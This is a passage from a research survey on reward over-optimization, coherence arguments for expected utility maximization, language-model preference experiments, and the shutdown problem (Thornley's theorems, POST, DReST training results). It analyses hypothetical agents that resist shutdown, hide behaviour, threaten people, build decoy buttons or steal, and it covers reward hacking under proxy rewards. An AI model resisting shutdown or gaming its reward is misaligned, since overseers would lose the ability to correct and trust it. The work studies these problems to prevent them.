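The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails. Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. A search for high-scoring text found only a string so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average reward. This leaves unexplained the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training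 early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

### When the proxy is right about ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) cite quantilizers as an alternative approach but start from a different assumption, that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when the Berkeley researchers trained self-driving cars in a simulator to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic flowing freely, leaving other drivers stuck waiting to join.

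Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, above zero, with the true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They prove a lower bound on the true gain, measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

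If r = 0.8, a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation must have a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. The same bound applies to quantilizers in a one-step task. With the same r and normally distributed proxy scores, sampling from the top 30% guarantees a true gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. Sampling from the top 1% does not guarantee any improvement, because the bound subtracts about 6 from a proxy gain of about 2.7.

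Their χ² divergence compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, not just how they choose actions in a given state. This helps when a policy makes repeated choices, because small differences at each step can add up. In a diabetes simulator, for example, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

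The table gives the true reward in two of their five environments (higher is better).

| Training method | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on action choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on action choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | Same as the row above |

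For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two χ² penalties are equivalent, and their advantage over KL was small. The results for all methods use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength in some other way.

### Over-optimization at inference time

Best-of-n needs no further training of the language model, so anyone with enough computing power can increase n when the model is answering. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that increasing n can do serious harm even when the reward model is accurate on average. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's responses. In some problems, best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε. This lower bound is about 1.7ε at n = 100 and 17ε at n = 10,000.

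One response is to select less strictly for the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies "soft" best-of-n, which gives finer control over how far the output moves from the original model towards the highest-scoring response. Another response is to correct the scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased. Accuracy kept rising with a method called "caution", which is based on pessimism about uncertain rewards.

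Few methods do much better than best-of-n when it is used in moderation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest possible gain in reward under a KL penalty of strength λ. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its gain is λ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the new policy to the old and one from the old to the new. In tests, best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But the reward in this trade-off is the one the system optimizes. If it is a proxy, the result moves further from what people want as the penalty weakens and the proxy's errors grow.

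In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, MIT researchers Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) return to the question of how far to optimize. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula relates performance to the KL budget and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It also holds for policy tilting, which reweights responses by their reward. With such a formula, a developer could choose n based on the amount of data available, whereas Taylor's bound requires an estimate of the base model's hidden cost.

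## Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

As Thorstad notes, arguments that AI agents will pursue power often assume that the agents are close to expected utility maximizers. Omohundro and Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this of advanced agents. They argued that if no utility function fits an agent's choices, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, as happens to Omohundro's traveller, who keeps moving between Memphis, New York and Chicago. They concluded that an advanced agent must choose as a maximizer would, because it would not accept such trades.

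Philosophers call the series of trades a money pump, and writers on AI safety call the whole argument a coherence argument. Yudkowsky set out the argument informally in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the wiki Arbital. He compared the theorems behind it to spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure.

### Four axioms and a missing step

In the best known of these theorems, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries, or gambles, satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

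| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

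The theorem is not about trades or losses, and it does not imply that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the other results that people cite and found that none of them implies this either. Dutch book theorems involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links maximizing expected utility to avoiding policies that some other policy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro had tried to derive expected utility maximization from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, and Thornley points out that he overlooked completeness and continuity.

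Rohin Shah replied in the comments on the post that every theorem has assumptions, and he proved a small coherence theorem himself. His agent names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can profit by leading it around a loop, it will never pay for all three moves from one world to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences but is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had already conceded that an agent with a price for every move has complete preferences by assumption. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics, but Shah still found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, since an English summary of a theorem rarely lists every assumption.

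### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something. It rules out one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case, which completeness rules out, a preferential gap.

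Let A be the egg and a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The owner prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. She trades A for B, and then B for A-minus. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she has lost a dollar and gained nothing. Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Unlike the traveller with circular preferences, the owner never wanted to make the trades and could have refused either one.

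Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up A, the owner refuses A-minus and keeps the album, which she likes no less. The rule also never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y, which the rule forbids because it is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so she would have kept X if she had looked ahead.

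The rule's drawback is that the owner's choices now depend on her history, so she has to remember what she turned down. Someone with the same tastes who had always owned the album could accept the egg without the dollar, but she has to refuse it. To an observer, she seems to prefer the album. If each refusal settles another comparison in this way, an agent that follows the rule might eventually act as if its preferences were complete.

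Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, studies a more general version of the rule, in which the agent compares whole plans. He proves that such an agent never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed, even when chance affects the results. The worry about completeness, which he calls trammelling, can come true when unforeseen offers arrive, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group and no two from different groups. Petersen proves that, when no chance events are involved, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The album's owner must refuse a surprise offer of the egg alone, but she could still accept or refuse the egg and the dollar if offered them again.

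Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent foresees its options. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its destination arbitrarily. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. After that choice, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan, and this behaviour matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to make agents accept shutdown.

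### Any behaviour maximizes something

A different objection would apply even if every axiom held. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah pointed out that for any behaviour, there is a utility function that it maximizes. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot does not pursue anything in the ordinary sense, and it has no use for power.

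The same move can excuse an agent that seems to have fallen for a money pump. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case each penny bought what it wanted at the time.

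In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but claims only that coherence arguments imply a tendency toward such behavior, not that they logically guarantee it.

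Any such connection requires limiting what the utility function can refer to. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, assumes that an agent's values concern only the state of the world at a chosen final time. Under this assumption, a robot's twitching can't be explained by a preference for twitching.

### The argument without an exploiter

Bales also doubts that advanced agents would avoid exploitation entirely. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if no member has circular preferences, and such boards survive in competitive markets. An agent gains nothing from protection against a trade that nobody will offer. Most real exploitation relies on threats, false information or superior knowledge, which coherent preferences don't prevent. Coherence also has drawbacks, since maximizing expected utility over detailed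 descriptions of the world takes an unmanageable amount of computation.

A money pump also cannot establish the continuity axiom. An agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of infinite suffering, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion. Such an agent violates continuity but never suffers a guaranteed loss.

Bales still thinks a weaker claim may be true. Pressure to make AI systems competent could push them to behave more like expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim supports few predictions without independent evidence about what the systems value.

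The strongest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. An agent that manages buildings might care only about the total energy and water it saves. If it spends a kilowatt-hour to save 2 litres of water in one building but declines to spend a kilowatt-hour to save 5 litres in another, it could reverse both decisions and save 3 more litres with the same energy. The agent is wasting water by its own standards, and training that rewards savings would tend to correct the mistake.

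Every other combination of answers to these two offers fits a single exchange rate between energy and water. An agent that avoids the waste therefore acts as if it had such a rate, even if it has a preferential gap between the two resources and chose its plan arbitrarily. This partly supports Omohundro's conclusion without the completeness axiom, but it depends on the agent caring only about the two totals. If the agent also cared about asking permission before changing anything, it might save less of both without wasting anything by its own standards. Shah similarly thinks, in his exchange with Thornley, that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed, and he finds some of those arguments plausible.

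### Are language models' preferences coherent?

Whether training pushes real systems towards coherence is partly an empirical question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². In their formula, the probability that a model picks x over y is:

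Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The formula was a better fit for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

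A coherence argument predicts this trend, but the method can't detect preferential gaps, because a model has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. The completeness index in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures only how likely a model is to pick one of the options offered, so a model full of gaps could get a perfect score. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly prove, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may answer differently each time. A better test for gaps would improve one option slightly, as with the dollar and the egg, and check whether the model's choices shift.

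Mazeika and colleagues also assume that each model has one preference ordering with random noise around it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, and the noise is the same for every option, the model should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain.

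That result alone does not refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula lets the noise differ between outcomes. If outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, nearly 0 and 10, the formula gives a 69% chance of choosing A over B, 52% for B over C and only 54% for A over C. Stable cycles are harder for the formula to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

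Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several orderings, each internally consistent. A model that used the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, much like the company board. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of about 4.9 equally weighted orderings, while explaining Gemma 4 31B's took one. But explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which US cities have more people also took about 4.9, so several orderings can reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values.

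Models' preferences also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two deployment contexts, and that the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A difference of about that size led the building manager to waste 3 litres of water. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found large inconsistencies in six models' estimates of how much a person would value flights, apartments and hotels. Those estimates concern someone else's preferences, but an assistant that books travel would act on them.

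According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), researchers have built working Dutch books and money pumps against language models. It also describes tests in which models widely violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though they complied substantially better when they did more reasoning. That improvement fits Bales's weaker claim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers some evidence against a general trend towards coherence. It divides a model's error into squared bias, from consistent mistakes, and variance, from inconsistent ones. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew, which can happen even when larger models make fewer mistakes.

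Even a coherent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one.

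## What have philosophers proved about agents that accept shutdown?

If a capable agent need not have complete preferences, designers could deliberately leave gaps in its preferences. Thornley proposes this as a way to make agents accept shutdown. His reasons come from three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024).

In Thornley's version of the problem, an agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is easy to shut down because it presumably doesn't know that people can do so and couldn't stop them. The theorems concern agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. Soares and colleagues had proved their results for expected utility maximizers, but Thornley assumes less about the agent, so his results cover more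 designs.

### From a preference to an action

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. For example, the probability of a press might be 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. The actions have no other effect on what happens later, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent.

| Assumption | What it requires |
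|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between prospects the agent is indifferent to leaves it indifferent |
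| Transitivity | The same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of that name |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one |

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause it. To prove this, note that all three actions lead to the same two prospects, except for the record of what the agent tried, which it doesn't care about. The agent is therefore choosing between a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of shutdown. If it prefers staying on, it prefers the 10% chance.

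The conclusion is hardly surprising, but the list of assumptions is useful to designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button, they must make it violate one of the assumptions or give it no preference about the button. Some violations wouldn't help, such as making the agent ignore backward induction, because it then couldn't think even one step ahead.

### Why useful agents care about the button

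The second theorem shows how hard it is for an agent with complete preferences to have no preference about shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length.

If an agent's preferences are complete, it lacks a preference between a short run and a long run only when it is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one, transitivity requires it to prefer 5 facts in a long run to those 3. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs and has a preference about the rest. An agent that distinguishes more finely between outcomes will more often care whether someone presses the button.

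The third theorem accounts for what an agent must give up to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it shuts down now or first spends one more step discovering nothing. Then it prefers discovering no facts now and 101 later to discovering 50 now and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to keep the button unpressed. An agent patient enough to give up 90 facts now for the same 101 later would also give up 90 to prevent shutdown.

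Thornley proves that a patient agent with complete and transitive preferences will sometimes sacrifice present utility to prevent or cause shutdown, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. An impatient agent is safer but less useful. The chess robot faces the same trade-off, since it leaves its switch alone only if it is impatient.

Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because an agent could also resist shutdown by hiding its behaviour, making threats, building a decoy button or getting other agents to help. Training might make the agent averse only to the methods that the trainers thought of, not to interference in general. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent from taking an exceptional opportunity, and a patient agent might decide that interfering was worthwhile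 despite the aversion.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's 2024 paper found no assumption that designers could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down. Completeness was the most promising candidate. The second and third theorems assume it, and the first applies only to agents that prefer one state of the button to the other. An agent with a preferential gap between running and shutting down has no such preference, and unlike utility indifference, the gap doesn't depend on an exact balance.

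*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops this idea into a proposal called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If it wants paperclips, it prefers five to four when the trajectories are equally long, but it has no preference between a short trajectory with no paperclips and a long one with a million.

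Thornley defines preferences as patterns of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that this doesn't make a POST agent choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Its chance of early shutdown might be 1% if it resists and 99% if it doesn't, but both lengths remain possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and POST permits preferences between those.

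If an agent satisfies POST and three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, it has no preference between lotteries whose possible lengths differ. Thornley then adds the condition that an agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, if an ice cream shop picked your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

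Together, these conditions imply that the agent never gives up anything of value to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. His main example is an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and that can use the resources for one paperclip to resist shutdown.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes later | Chance of later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
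|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length. It finds that resisting produces one fewer paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The argument works even though the agent's goal is undesirable.

Thornley extends the result to any situation where, for each way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that does at least as well at every length and better at some length. He thinks this is almost always true, since resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goal. In an exceptional case, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley recommends having several independent ways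 to shut the agent down.

A less clear-cut exception is when surviving would be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose an agent that resisted shutdown and survived would learn that it could make 10 paperclips at the later step rather than 2. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes later, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects this to cause little trouble because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

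### How a neutral agent spends its time

Neutrality also doesn't determine whether an agent should invest for the future. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by assuming, among other things, that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ calculates its expected utility for each possible length and adds up the results, ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't influence when it is shut down.

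Suppose such an agent can either add $1 to its user's account now or invest, which adds $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Designers choose how much weight to give each possible run length. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the shorter and longer runs, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The same rule also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, working honestly earns the user $1 now, and stealing earns $2. If the agent is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work gives it a 99% chance of still running then, and theft gives it a 1% chance. On average, the user would get $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. A neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent reaches the next step.

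Thornley replies that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This is an advantage over an agent that steals and resists shutdown, but it helps only if someone notices the theft. Some reckless acts also do harm that retraining can't undo.

Neutrality+ also does not remove the incentive behind Soares and colleagues' coin problem. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent can later earn $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut it down early if the result is good. In advance, the agent could build a device that resists shutdown after the good result. Among the cases where the agent runs longer, the device raises the share with the good result from 1 in 6 to 4 in 9. A neutral agent would build it for free, and with equal weights it would pay up to about 42 cents. Thornley expects such devices usually to cost too much, and an agent that did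 build one would have no reason to pay extra to hide it.

POST guarantees nothing about new agents that a POST agent builds. Thornley expects a POST agent to copy itself, since this is easy and the copies would also be neutral. Building a different kind of agent would probably require a training process, which people could watch for.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Designers can train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same game many times and gets less reward for choosing a run length it has already chosen often. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between short and long runs. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

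In round i, DReST multiplies the agent's reward by λ to the power n − (i − 1)/k, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run's length, and k is the number of lengths available. With λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run three times and the short run once gets 0.9 times the usual reward for another long run, and about 1.11 times for a short one. DReST also measures success as a share of what was available at the chosen length, so longer runs don't automatically earn more.

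Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested the method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025). They used gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can delay shutdown by entering a certain square. They scored agents on NEUTRALITY, which is how randomly the agent chooses the length of a run, and USEFULNESS, which is the expected share of the available coins it collects given that length. With two possible lengths, NEUTRALITY ranges from 0 to 1. Simple agents without neural networks learned to be both USEFUL and NEUTRAL.

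*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. The first version, from April, covered one language model. The June version, posted on LessWrong, covers Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The neural networks scored about 0.75 on NEUTRALITY and 0.74 on USEFULNESS in gridworlds they had not seen in training. They scored 11% or 18% higher on USEFULNESS than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The conventional agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting.

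For the language models, they wrote 2,048 training prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long one. Both models learned to split their choices almost evenly between the two good options. A harder test used 500 prompts of a kind that did not appear in training. As in the paperclip example, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each length, which raised its expected score.

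| Model | Mean probability of paying, before DReST | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST also produces Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never pay, and Qwen would still pay about three times in ten if it sampled its answers from these probabilities. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score at every length, so it had apparently learned something cruder than Neutrality.

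Cullen and colleagues measured the probability that each small model gave to labelled answers, not whether a capable agent would disable a switch. They also have yet to test the hypothesis that POST is easier to instil robustly than good values, which is what makes it attractive as a backup. One reason to believe the hypothesis is that trainers can easily observe the length of a run, whereas "manipulating the button" has no simple definition.

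### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but questions its relevance to catastrophes, because a request to shut down could change what an agent prefers. His dog, left alone, prefers to eat something foul it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it when he asks. Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down, whereas in the dangerous case people have presumably already asked.

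A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose running is normally worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2 and a disaster is worth −1,000. If the agent thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%, running is worth about 9. If a request raises its estimate to 1%, running is worth about −0.1 and the agent prefers shutdown. All six assumptions still hold, but the theorem now implies that the agent will try to get the button pressed. The robot in the off-switch game defers for much the same reason.

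A request also changes the history that the agent is judging. An agent that cares about people's wishes may not mind interfering with a button in itself, but still mind doing so after someone has told it to stop. It would then violate the assumption that the agent is indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button.

Both arguments require an agent that cares enough about what people want. Asking the paperclip agent to stop would tell it that people were unhappy, which doesn't affect how many paperclips it can make. Thornley, in papers written before Thorstad's, starts from the worry that an agent may not care enough. He treats full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown as the first two lines of defence, and POST as a third in case both fail.

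Thorstad replies in effect that this assumes too much. Building agents that always do what people want is difficult, but it doesn't follow that an agent would cause a catastrophe after being emphatically warned not to. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. The disagreement still depends on what goals training produces, as it did after the power-seeking theorems. Thornley's theorems don't answer that question, although someone who thinks agents are unlikely to be indifferent to people might still want a backup.

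### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also objects to the backup itself. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they would be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That person mistakenly ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that its actions can give it more time to do good work.

In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 4. A perfectly trained DReST agent chooses each length half the time and averages 3, yet both agents have a USEFULNESS of 100%. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, the ordinary agent would get 1,000 and the DReST agent would average 501. Cullen and colleagues report gains in USEFULNESS, but these gains don't resolve Thorstad's objection. They acknowledge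 that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in that sense too.

Thornley had discussed a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay a shady character to protect their car. Refusing is a mistake if they would rather pay and keep their windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. That defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still lose money.

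His better reply limits the cases in which the loss occurs. Designers can define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that other ways of ceasing to function don't count. A neutral rubbish-collecting robot would then still wait for a gap in the traffic if, for example, waiting guaranteed 3 units of work and crossing now gave it an even chance of 4 or none. The remaining loss comes from cases like the theft, where the agent's conduct affects when people send the signal. How often such cases arise in real work is an empirical question.

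### Agents that want to shut down, or must obey first

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take almost the opposite approach in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). As Cullen and colleagues describe it, the proposal is to give an agent the goal of shutting itself down and have it do useful work to reach that goal. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but by Thornley's first theorem it will try to get the shutdown button pressed, which his second requirement forbids.

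It is difficult to get useful work from an agent that accepts shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has zero. That agent shuts down at the first opportunity, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. To get a task done, designers would have to keep shutdown out of the agent's reach until it finished. They would also have to make the task easier than frightening people into pressing the button, the danger that Soares and colleagues saw in large rewards for shutdown.

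Like Thornley, Benavoli and colleagues study incomplete preferences, but mainly because people can't always compare the options a machine asks them to rank. To handle shutdown, they change a different axiom. They model the problem as an assistance game in which the human also gives a shutdown instruction. When they assume that total value is the sum of the instruction's value and the task's value, and that the value of shutting down doesn't depend on what the human has said, they recover Thornley's result that the robot can't be both useful and easy to shut down.

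Benavoli and colleagues' robot values shutdown only when the human asks for it. They make obedience infinitely more important than the task, so the robot compares options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, and they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. If obedience had only a finite value, a robot that lost 100 units by evading shutdown would still evade it for a task worth 101. Nayebi gets a similar ranking from finite weights by limiting how much the task can be worth.

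Under strict priority, an uncertain robot that compares the probability of disobeying before anything else will give up any amount of useful work to reduce that probability slightly. It might spend all its time checking that its switch works, as Soares and colleagues feared. Designers also have to teach the robot what counts as evading shutdown, and Benavoli and colleagues concede that preferences which depend on the instruction are hard to learn from data. With POST, designers don't have to define evasion, but the agent doesn't value obedience and allows shutdown only because resisting would use up resources.

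## What have later experiments taken from the formal work?

The DReST experiments tested a reward that Thornley's group had designed to produce the preferences in his theory. Few other experiments depend on the formal work as much. Some researchers have built the model that a theory describes, and some have tested one of a theory's predictions. Others have studied behaviour that the theorems cover, such as resistance to shutdown, but cite the theorems only as background.

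### An assistance game in Minecraft

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant put up a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. The plan plays the part of θ, the private reward parameter in a CIRL game. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns both of them 1, and each mistake costs them 1. (The paper's formula for this has the sign reversed.)

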